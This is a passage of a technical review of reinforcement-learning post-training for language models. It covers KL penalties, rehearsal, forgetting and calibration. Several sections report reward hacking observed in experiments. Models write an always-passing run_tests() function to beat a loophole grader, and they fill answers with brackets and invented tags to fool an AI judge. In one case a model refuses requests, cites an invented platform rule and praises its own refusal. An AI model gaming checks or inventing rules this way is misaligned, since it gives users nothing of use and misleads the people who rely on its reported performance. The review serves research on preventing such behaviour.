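d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, rehearse something newer still, namely correct solutions that turn up in the course of reward training. Their problems have several valid answers. One asks the model to colour the points of a graph so that no two linked points match, and another to choose ingredients for a snack within nutritional limits. Whenever the model finds a new kind of solution, the method stores one example, and it then applies prediction loss to the stored examples with equal weight. A solution found once gets as much practice as one found a thousand times.

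The team also trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with six KL penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.3, which allows a direct comparison with rehearsal. They measured success as the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts, and diversity as the chance that two correct answers are different solutions. Neither method was better on every task. On the snack problems, a coefficient of 0.3 gave a diversity of 0.93 and a success rate of 0.83, compared with 0.56 and 0.80 for rehearsal. On algebra problems, the same coefficient gave a diversity of 0.10 but a success rate of only 0.21, compared with 0.04 and 0.82 for rehearsal. On graph colouring, no coefficient matched rehearsal's combination of success and diversity.

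The starting model's performance on each task explains much of the pattern. It already had a diversity of 0.91 on the snack problems, so staying close to it worked well. In algebra it was often wrong, and a penalty strong enough to preserve its behavior also preserved its errors. Rehearsal has the opposite limit, because it can preserve only what the model has happened to find.

Diversity of this sort is different from calibration, though the two are easily confused. A model can lose variety without becoming overconfident. If a graph has six valid colourings, a model that always gives the same one is always right, and its certainty is justified. d'Aliberti and colleagues found something close to this in GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026. All 1,024 of its answers to 128 graph problems were valid, but eight attempts at one problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average.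 A benchmark that counts distinct correct solutions also wouldn't detect overconfidence on a question with only one right answer.

### Why reward training may forget little without a penalty

Some reward training seems to preserve old abilities without rehearsal. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, either by supervised fine-tuning or by reward. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. At equal accuracy on the new task, the reward-trained models kept much more of their old ability than the supervised models did. TruthfulQA was one of six benchmarks used to measure old ability, and the others tested knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction-following, so the main comparison provides little evidence about truthfulness in particular.

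Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the best predictor of forgetting across training methods was the forward KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task. They could study this most thoroughly in a toy network that had learned to recognise both digits and clothing and was then trained further to tell odd digits from even ones. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much this network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

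The toy network also provided better evidence than a correlation. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even digit, so many sets of labels were equally right, and the team could calculate which were closest to the original network's own outputs. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reward training, so forgetting depended more on what the network learned to output than on the training algorithm.

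On this account, reward training causes little forgetting because the model learns from its own answers. Training makes the good answers it already gives more likely, so the model tends to end near where it started, whereas supervised examples can move it arbitrarily far. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a version of this in an idealised setting, where training on a pass/fail reward converges to the policy closest to the original among those that always succeed.

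That theorem does not show that calibration is preserved. The closest always-successful policy still gives failing answers a probability of zero, so a policy that moves only a little, in the theorem's sense, can still become completely certain.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty by removing it. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, and measured how much average accuracy fell on other tasks, including two safety tests. For Llama 3.1 8B, supervised training on a larger model's answers lowered this average by 28 to 39 percentage points. Reward training lowered it by 3.4 points when the task was instruction-following and did not lower it for the other two. Removing the penalty, which had a coefficient of 0.05, made little difference to the balance between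 learning and forgetting, except for Llama trained on instruction-following.

Fresh data did reduce forgetting. Models trained to imitate their own correct answers forgot a great deal when those answers were all sampled before training, but forgot little or nothing when the team sampled new ones at the start of each pass through the data. Models trained with a plain reward-training algorithm, without the usual adjustment for average reward, also forgot little, although they learned less.

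Both papers find that learning from the model's own current answers protects old abilities, even without a KL penalty. They disagree about whether the distance a model moves from its starting point is the underlying cause of forgetting. Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting didn't always hold in their experiments. The failure of one-off sampling is also evidence against the distance explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the correct answers among a model's own samples form the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so imitating them should have caused little forgetting. The distance explanation might still fit if the imitating models overshot that distribution, for instance by fitting a small sample too closely, but checking this would require their measured divergence.

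The effect of forward KL on forgetting depends on whose answers it measures distance from. Chen and colleagues describe supervised training as minimising a forward KL and reward training as minimising a reverse one, and they find that the reverse one leads to less forgetting. Their supervised loss measures distance from the new task's answers, and learning to cover all of those can displace old ones. Li and colleagues recommend forward KL, but as a penalty that measures distance from the old model's answers, which protects those answers by training the new model to keep covering them.

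However, a model that learns from its own answers can still lose abilities. InstructGPT learned this way, with a KL penalty as well, and still lost abilities when pretraining data wasn't mixed into its training. Its human-preference reward, older base model or instruction tuning could explain the difference.

The choice of measure may also hide some of the damage. Chen and colleagues found almost no loss in Llama 3.1 8B when they scored its accuracy. Li and colleagues trained the same model on database queries, gave it many attempts at each mathematics problem, and found that reward training alone had lowered its score by 8 points. The comparison is loose because the training tasks differ, but accuracy depends mainly on a model's most likely answer, while repeated attempts also test the less likely ones. Calibration depends on both. A model that becomes overconfident in its most likely answer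 also gives that answer more often, so a test of forgetting that scores accuracy may even show an improvement.

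## Experiments that vary the KL penalty and count reward hacking

A KL penalty could reduce reward hacking in three ways. It could delay hacking, so that a fixed-length run ends before the model learns an exploit. It could lower the rate at which hacking eventually levels off. Or it could slow all learning equally, so that the model hacks less only because it has changed less, and stopping training sooner would have the same effect. To tell these effects apart, researchers need to compare true performance at several penalty strengths, including zero, using a measure that plays no part in training.

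### Over-optimisation measured against a gold model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, devised the experiment that much later work follows. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at the scale needed, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead. They had this "gold" model choose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter language model using a proxy's scores as the reward and tracked the gold model's scores for the same answers.

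The proxy score kept rising during training, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score closely followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. The peak lies at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. If $a$ is three times $b$, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of about 55 nats and is back at its starting level by about 400. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, and so a later and higher peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those on which the proxy had trained. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

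Most of the 2022 runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one at several strengths, the gold score followed the same curve against KL divergence in every run, and a stronger penalty made the run settle earlier on that curve. They therefore compare the penalty to early stopping. At a given divergence, the penalised runs had higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. They warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

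Early stopping still has some value. A developer without a gold model can't see where the gold score peaks, and a KL penalty of the right strength would keep the model near that peak. But finding the right strength requires some measure of true quality, such as human ratings.

The 2022 experiment is also a reason not to treat divergence as a general measure of hacking. Choosing the highest-scoring of 1,000 sampled answers moves the output only about 5.9 nats from the original model, whereas reward training moved it much further to reach similar scores. The training algorithm, PPO, also limits how far each update moves the model from its recent state. This limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on distance from the starting model, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

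### Learned reward models and judges since 2022

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with much stronger models. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges on its scores and used one with 14 billion parameters to reward Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and found similar reward hacking in the gold scores at every coefficient, which agrees with the 2022 result.

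The same study shows that a gold score can also be hacked, so a rising gold score doesn't prove that answers are improving. When the training judge reasoned before giving a score, the Llama model also won high marks from the gold judge by refusing the request, inventing a platform rule that forbade it, and adding a note that praised the refusal. Liu and colleagues found this strategy throughout the 100 outputs they inspected. Those runs had no KL penalty, so they don't show whether one would have helped.

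A KL penalty helped more in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on three kinds of reward. The first was a reward model fitted to the preferences of GPT-4.1 Nano. The second was an AI judge that saw the right answer to a school maths problem and scored the model's solution from 1 to 5. The third was a rule that compared the model's final answer with the right one. Both maths rewards also gave points for formatting.

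The team did not count individual hacks, so readers have to infer hacking from true performance. In the first three rows of the table, true performance is the percentage of answers that GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to a reference answer, and in the other rows it is the percentage of maths problems solved.

| Reward | Model size | Before reward training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
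|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.5B | 12.8 | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| AI judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |
| Answer check | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Answer check | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |

The KL penalty improved true performance at every model size under both learned rewards. The effect was largest for the 1.5B model trained with the AI judge. This model solved almost no problems after training without a restraint, but solved 55.5% after training with the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues found that unrestrained training with this judge produced answers full of brackets and invented tags, which the judge scored highly.

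The reward-model rows are also evidence that the penalty does more than early stopping. The team stopped each of those runs early according to its win rate, yet the penalised models still finished 4 to 9 points ahead of those trained without the penalty. Part of that lead may be luck, because the team tried up to five penalty strengths and kept the best. But the 1.5B result covers three repetitions of the whole process, including new reward models, so luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

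With the answer check, there was little reward hacking for the penalty to prevent, and it still slowed learning. It lowered accuracy by 8 points in the 0.5B model and made almost no difference in the 1.5B model. The team had not tuned the penalty's coefficient of 0.05 for maths, so a weaker penalty might have lowered accuracy less. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty, while those of Kimi K2 kept it.

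Gradient regularisation, the alternative method in the table, penalises the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the reward changes as the network's weights change. This makes training favour flat maxima over sharp ones, without limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. To estimate the penalty's effect, the method computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, and computes the gradient again.

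The reasoning is that true quality should not jump between nearly identical answers, so a sharp peak in the score is probably the scorer's error. The supporting proof assumes that outputs vary continuously with normally distributed noise, but text does not vary this way. The method would also offer no protection if the scorer were wrong over a wide, flat region.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about distance from the starting model when it trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries. Raising the KL coefficient kept the model closer but limited its exploration of better answers. A method that suppressed only the updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher gold score at a moderate divergence. A KL penalty penalizes useful and harmful changes alike, so it will tend to perform worse than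 any method that can distinguish between them.

### An automatic check with a loophole

Researchers can count hacks directly in programming tasks. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. For each problem, they told the model that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate its solution, but the grader accepted any version of this function that the model supplied, as long as it ran without an error. An empty function therefore earned the same top reward as a correct program.

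The team counted an answer as a hack if its program was wrong and it defined a test function that always passes. They measured accuracy with the real tests on 150 held-out problems. During training, they used a system message (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) that described the model as an expert programmer. For evaluation, they used this message and three alternatives: no message, a generic "helpful assistant" message, and one that forbade reward hacking. All figures below are percentages averaged over three runs.

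| Training | Hacking, training message | Highest hacking, any message | Accuracy, training message | Accuracy, average of four messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 38.0 | 39.5 |
| Reward, no restraint | 49.8 | 54.7 | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Reward, KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 40.7 | 40.3 |
| Reward, message permitting the hack | 42.7 | 45.1 | 39.1 | 39.1 |
| Reward, persona-preserving penalty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 |

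The unrestrained model hacked on about half the problems, including 53.6% of the time when the message forbade it. The ordinary KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.05, eliminated the hacking but also most of the accuracy gain. Averaged over the four messages, accuracy rose 4.5 points with unrestrained reward training and 0.8 points with the penalty.

With the training message, the unrestrained model's accuracy and hacking rate sum to 95%, so nearly every answer qualified for the top reward. Hacks had replaced more failures than correct solutions. The penalised model's answers qualified on only 41% of problems. Of the 54-point difference, about 50 points were hacks and about 5 were correct programs. The loss of accuracy is less certain than the fall in hacking, because accuracy varied by several points between runs.

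Another remedy, inoculation prompting, did worse. It trains the model with a system message that describes the loophole and permits using it, in the hope that the model won't use it when the message is absent. Hacking remained common under all four evaluation messages, and accuracy was no better than before training.

### Delayed discovery or a lower final rate

The reward still favored hacking under the KL penalty, even though the KL row shows zero. The exploit scored 3 points more than a failed program, so with a coefficient of 0.05 the formula for the optimum multiplies the exploit's odds against failure by $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. The training algorithm rescales rewards, which changes this number but leaves it enormous. A model trained to the optimum would almost certainly hack on problems it couldn't solve. The runs lasted only 200 updates, and the penalty probably slowed the changes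 that led models trained without it to discover and repeat the exploit.

Small differences in how often a model tries something can determine whether it learns it. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing a particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which initially produced it about 3.5% of the time, learned it after about 40 steps without progress. Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5%, never learned it. The models also differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the idea that training can't reinforce an answer the model hardly ever gives. Giving credit for partial matches removed this barrier. A KL penalty that works by keeping an exploit rare may therefore fail if the reward also gives credit for steps towards the exploit.

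The persona-preserving penalty in the table is also a KL penalty, but Zhao and colleagues applied it under a different prompt from the one used for reward. The model earned its reward under the expert-programmer message, while the penalty compared its answers with the original model's when neither had a message. They theorize that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every message, so preserving that persona limits how far a new habit can spread. The method almost eliminated hacking and kept the gain in accuracy. At a coefficient of 0.01, the hacking rate was still at most 0.7% under ordinary messages, but it rose to 7.6% under a message that invited the exploit.

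Hacking also disappeared with the training message, which is surprising because the penalty did not apply there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the exploit less likely in all contexts, so reward training had fewer chances to find it. A second experiment supports this explanation. They taught Qwen3-4B to hack from worked examples, so it had nothing to discover. A similar penalty then left hacking at 74% under the training message, but lowered the average rate under other messages from 70% to 11%. The penalty seems able to keep a model from finding a hack or carrying it into other contexts, but not to remove one that training teaches directly.

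The comparison with the ordinary KL penalty is not quite even. Both penalties had a coefficient of 0.05, but the ordinary one restrained learning more because it acted directly on the answers that earned the reward. A weaker ordinary penalty might have preserved more accuracy, though one that was too weak would not prevent hacks.

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, which was too weak to prevent reward hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole, and tested it on problems without one. In the ordinary run, training reward rose to nearly 0.9 within about 50 updates. True reward peaked at 0.505, fell to 0.19 after one pass through the data and reached zero after two. Every run had the same KL penalty,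 so the experiment doesn't measure how much difference the penalty made.

Gradient regularisation failed here too. It slowed the decline in true reward, which was 0.39 after one pass but also ended at zero. An exploit that works reliably on every problem may form a wide, flat maximum, which the method does not protect against.

Deng and colleagues instead restrict the direction of each update. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record the main directions in which its weights change. During reward training, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. With the five strongest directions, true reward was still 0.529 after two passes. But two passes are roughly 190 updates at their settings, and the runs with five or ten directions began hacking at about update 200, so the method only delayed hacking in those runs. The version with a single direction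 had not reached the same level of hacking after 400 updates. The method also needs clean training examples, which the other methods in the comparison did not use.

Reward hacking depends on how many problems an exploit works on, as well as on the KL penalty. The empty test function works on every LeetCode problem, so each success teaches the model something it can reuse. In the multiplication tasks of *Wrong the Same Way*, wrong answers that the checker accepted started as about 13% of all accepted answers. Without a KL penalty, this share fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem, and rose to 16% when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. Tripling the learning rate in the second case raised the share to about 73%. Two teams with the same penalty could therefore get opposite results because their loopholes or learning rates differ.

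For the same reason, it is hard to draw a firm line between learned rewards and automatic checks. When a check is sound, there is little hacking for a KL penalty to prevent, so the penalty mainly slows learning. But a check with a reusable loophole can lead to hacking as severe as that under a weak AI judge, and the penalty may then help or fail depending on its strength and the length of training. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied simulated rule systems with loopholes and found that a KL penalty changed the models' behaviour only slightly.

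### Prediction loss in experiments on hacking

A KL penalty differs from a prediction loss on text, so these results give little evidence about whether a pretraining mix would reduce reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues mention InstructGPT's pretraining mix as related work but do not include it in their comparisons. InstructGPT still needed a KL penalty alongside the mix.

The worked-example experiments of Zhao and colleagues come closest to testing a prediction loss. In one version, they sampled answers from the original model with no system message, then trained on those answers alongside the examples of hacking. This is rehearsal with an ordinary prediction loss, but on the model's own chat answers instead of pretraining data.

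| Model | Training | Hacking under the training message | Hacking under other messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Hacking examples only | 69.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | With rehearsal | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hacking examples only | 87.9% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With rehearsal | 86.7% | 25.0% |

Rehearsal greatly reduced hacking under other system messages but not under the one used in training. This fits the theory that a model can confine a change to one kind of prompt, and a pretraining mix differs from a coding prompt much more than one system message differs from another. But these models learned to hack from examples, whereas in reward training they would first have to discover the exploit. Rehearsal might also make that discovery less likely, but Zhao and colleagues tested only the KL version of their method in reward training, so their results don't show whether it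 does.

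## Calibration of released models before and after post-training

Outside researchers have measured calibration in many released models before and after post-training, but each developer had already chosen a single training recipe. Whether those recipes kept a predictive objective therefore limits what the comparisons can show about its effect.

### What published recipes keep

Few published recipes keep a prediction loss during reward training. An exception is Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. Its technical report describes a "PTX" loss, a label also used for InstructGPT, but the loss applies to hand-selected, high-quality samples. This is closer to rehearsing chosen examples than to training on a pretraining mix, because curated samples don't have the statistics of raw web text. Moonshot AI also kept a KL penalty, which the developers of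 GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped.

Most of the measurements below concern three other model families: Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Google's report describes training a model to predict the outputs of a larger post-trained model (distillation), followed by reward training. Alibaba's report describes supervised tuning, then training on preferred and rejected answers, then reward training. Meta trained on preferences, adding a prediction loss on the preferred answers with a weight of 0.2, and did not follow this with reward training. None of the three reports describes mixing raw pretraining text into the later stages. Comparing these models before and after post-training can therefore show how much calibration is lost with current methods, but not how much mixing in pretraining text would have preserved.

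Developers now publish little about their models' calibration. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The exception they name is the GPT-4 report, which is older.

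### GPT-4 and an early repair

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) contains two calibration plots for part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The base model's points lie almost on the diagonal, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training the ECE is 0.074, and the report states that post-training hurt calibration significantly.

OpenAI calculated GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 over all four options of each question, which makes overconfidence look smaller than it would if only the model's favourite option counted. Suppose a model always gives its favourite 97% and each other option 1%, and the favourite is right 70% of the time. If only favourites count, the error is 0.27. If all four options count, the rejected ones contribute gaps of just 0.09 each, and the average falls to 0.135. Most later studies count only the favourite, so their figures are not comparable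 with GPT-4's.

A year earlier, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reported the same kind of damage in Anthropic's models and a simple way to repair much of it. The largest base model, with 52 billion parameters, was well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, even those in TruthfulQA, provided that the prompt listed the lettered options. Format mattered a good deal, though. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model chose that option too rarely, and both accuracy and calibration suffered.

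They then tested a model that had gone through reward training for helpfulness and harmlessness. It looked badly miscalibrated. The repair was to raise the temperature, a number $T$ that flattens the model's probabilities:

$$p_i^{(T)}=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T=1$ the probabilities don't change. At $T=2.5$, a 95% to 5% split between two answers becomes 76% to 24%, and an even split stays even. Kadavath and colleagues used $T=2.5$ on three separate tests, and it largely fixed calibration on all of them.

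The two-answer example from the theory of KL penalties suggests why adjusting a single number, the temperature, can reverse so much of the change in a model's confidence. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a reward for correctness turned confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 into 0.69, 0.84, 0.93 and 0.98. A temperature of 1.9 turns them back into 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.88, because the reward roughly doubled the log odds at every level and temperature divides them all by the same number. If raters instead prefer answer A for its style, regardless of whether it is right, a model that was evenly divided between A and B ends up favouring A, and no temperature will restore the even split.

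Anthropic's reward came from human preferences, so it could have distorted confidence in that second way, but it apparently did so only a little on these three tests. Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment, however, and warned that more intensive reward training might distort calibration in ways that such a repair could not fix.

### Eight open models on one exam

The most extensive recent figures for multiple-choice questions come from *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025). It reports tests of base models and the developers' own post-trained versions on several benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU with ten options per question. The last column of the table gives the post-trained model's error rate, which is the ECE it would have if it were completely certain of every answer.

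| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | ECE before | ECE after | ECE if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2 | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 28.1 | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
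| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 | 37.7 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.62 |

Accuracy hardly changed in most rows, but ECE at least tripled in every row. The three larger Gemma models came close to the highest ECE that overconfidence can produce. Their ECE fell with model size, from 0.64 to 0.48, but only because the larger models made fewer errors. Relative to the last column, the 27B model was as overconfident as the 4B model.

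Hu and colleagues found that the Gemma models' average confidence on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from around 40% to over 90% during post-training. The 12B model's accuracy on GPQA barely changed, going from 35% to 34%.

Llama's calibration worsened the least after post-training, by a clear margin. This comparison can't show whether the prediction loss that Meta kept during preference training is the reason, because Llama also differs from the other models in its pretraining, its tuning data, and its lack of a final stage of reward training, any of which could matter more. It is also doubtful that a prediction loss on preferred answers protects calibration, since it leaves out the rejected answers, which would show the model how often it goes wrong.

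Gemma's recipe raises the opposite puzzle, because it includes distillation, which is a form of prediction training. A proper loss trains a model to match whatever distribution it is given. If the larger model was already overconfident, the smaller one would learn to be overconfident too, and a more effective loss would make it copy that overconfidence more closely. This could explain Gemma's figures, but nobody has tested it. Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for all of post-training, so their results can't separate the effects of distillation from those of the reward training that followed.

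### Averaging the two sets of weights

The same study tested weight averaging, which had preserved abilities in earlier work on the alignment tax. It needs no further training, and the weights of a merged model are

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{post}}$$

The table gives results for a close variant of the formula that follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. The straight line gave nearly the same calibration. IFEval checks whether a model follows instructions such as a minimum word count. The last column gives the share of hard competition math problems each model solved.

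| Model | $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | Hard mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 (base) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 |
| | 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| | 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 |
| | 1 (post-trained) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 (base) | 43.6 | 0.063 | 29.4 | 22.6 |
| | 0.5 | 45.5 | 0.148 | 51.4 | 28.7 |
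| | 0.9 | 45.0 | 0.277 | 56.8 | 35.8 |
| | 1 (post-trained) | 43.1 | 0.451 | 71.4 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 (base) | 32.7 | 0.059 | 7.8 | 5.9 |
| | 0.5 | 36.5 | 0.049 | 23.7 | 11.5 |
| | 0.9 | 37.7 | 0.064 | 39.2 | 15.3 |
| | 1 (post-trained) | 37.7 | 0.191 | 73.0 | 19.9 |

Halfway merging undid about half of Gemma's loss of calibration and more than three quarters of Qwen's. Both merged models were also more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either of the models they combined, and Hu and colleagues stress this improvement in both calibration and accuracy. But people use post-trained models because they follow instructions, and the halfway merges did this badly. Gemma's IFEval score fell from 77% to 48%. For Llama, moving a tenth of the way back to the base model removed nearly all the miscalibration but cut the IFEval score almost in half.

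Gemma at $\lambda=0.9$ looks like the best trade-off between instruction-following and calibration, since it kept its instruction-following and lost a fifth of its excess ECE, but it also became less safe. On ToxiGen, a test concerning toxic language, post-training had raised the 12B model's safety score from 43 to 86, and the 0.9 merge scored 58. Qwen's score fell from 83 to 58 at the same setting, slightly below its base model. Hu and colleagues reply that no merge is less safe than a base model that anyone can already download. That addresses a worry about misuse but doesn't much help a developer who wants to release a calibrated assistant.

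Merging also improved scores on SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the distribution of a group of people's answers. The best merged Gemma scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base model and 18.2 for the post-trained one. To match a spread of human answers, a model must both understand the question and leave probability on several options, and each parent model seems to lack one of these abilities.

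These results make it plausible that a model kept closer to its base during training would be better calibrated. They are only indirect evidence for a KL penalty, because the penalty limits changes in a model's answers rather than its weights, and usually measures those changes from an instruction-tuned model rather than the base. The results also suggest that staying close to the base preserves calibration at the expense of the behaviour developers want from post-training.

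### Open answers and step-by-step reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their theory of calibration on answers that models write themselves, rather than multiple-choice letters, in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems, one at grade-school level (GSM8K) and one mostly at competition level, and two sets of factual questions. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence and, for mathematics, after reasoning step by step. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Confidence was again the share of answers in the largest group, and accuracy was how often that group was right.

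Almost all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Whether they answered in a word or a sentence made no difference, and their size made hardly any. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were much less accurate than models with 70 billion, but their probabilities matched their accuracy about as well.

Other studies have found that calibration improves with size. Kadavath and colleagues found this on multiple-choice questions, and so did *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which tested eight sizes of Pythia, a family of base models built for research. On MMLU, all the Pythia models scored barely above chance, but the larger ones were less confident in their answers. The disagreement between studies may come from the question format, since small models can have trouble with the lettered layout itself.

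Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. But base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on mathematics. Suppose a model reaches the right answer in 60% of its attempts at a problem and scatters the rest over many different wrong answers. The most common answer is then almost always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 0.6. If every problem is like this, accuracy is near 100% and the calibration error is about 0.4.

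Reward training that concentrates probability on the leading answer would improve calibration in that situation, up to a point. Consistent with this, post-trained models reasoning step by step were still underconfident on grade-school problems, where the leading answer is usually right, and overconfident on the harder set.

The theory predicted poor calibration wherever a model can't tell in advance what distribution of answers it will give. To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues gave five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model a small trainable add-on that had to predict the distribution of the model's own final answers from the question alone. The models were well calibrated where the add-on predicted well and poorly calibrated where it predicted badly, which was mainly on step-by-step reasoning. The add-on was never shown which answers were correct, so its performance isn't simply another measure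 of what the model knows.

Comparing a base model that answers immediately with one of the reasoning models that developers now release mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of reasoning before answering. Reasoning alone can shift calibration in either direction. The study by Nakkiran and colleagues helps separate the two effects because it tests base and post-trained models, each with and without reasoning.

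### Which stage does the damage

If a predictive objective protects calibration, the damage should appear during reward training, which lacks the prediction loss used in supervised tuning. The evidence on this is conflicting.

Nakkiran and colleagues found what the theory predicts in models descended from Mistral-7B. A version with supervised tuning was nearly as well calibrated as the base model, but a version further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO) was much worse calibrated. DPO trains a model to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, without a separate reward model. Unlike most before-and-after comparisons, this one holds the base model and the supervised stage fixed, but it covers only one family of 7-billion-parameter models, and DPO isn't reward training in the strict sense.

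Zhu and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they tuned LLaMA-7B separately on two sets of example answers and tested its calibration on ordinary text, factual statements and MMLU. Supervised tuning made calibration worse, and more so with more passes through the data. One set, Alpaca, contains 52,000 instructions and answers that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks. Volunteers wrote the answers in the other. Alpaca did more harm, even when the researchers cut both sets to the same size. Reward training the Alpaca-tuned model afterwards did no clear further damage.

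That last result is weaker than it looks. The reward training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. In the same paper's supervised experiments, LoRA prevented most of the damage that full tuning caused, so reward training that updated every weight might have done more harm. Training on Alpaca had also already made the starting model overconfident, which left less room for a decline.

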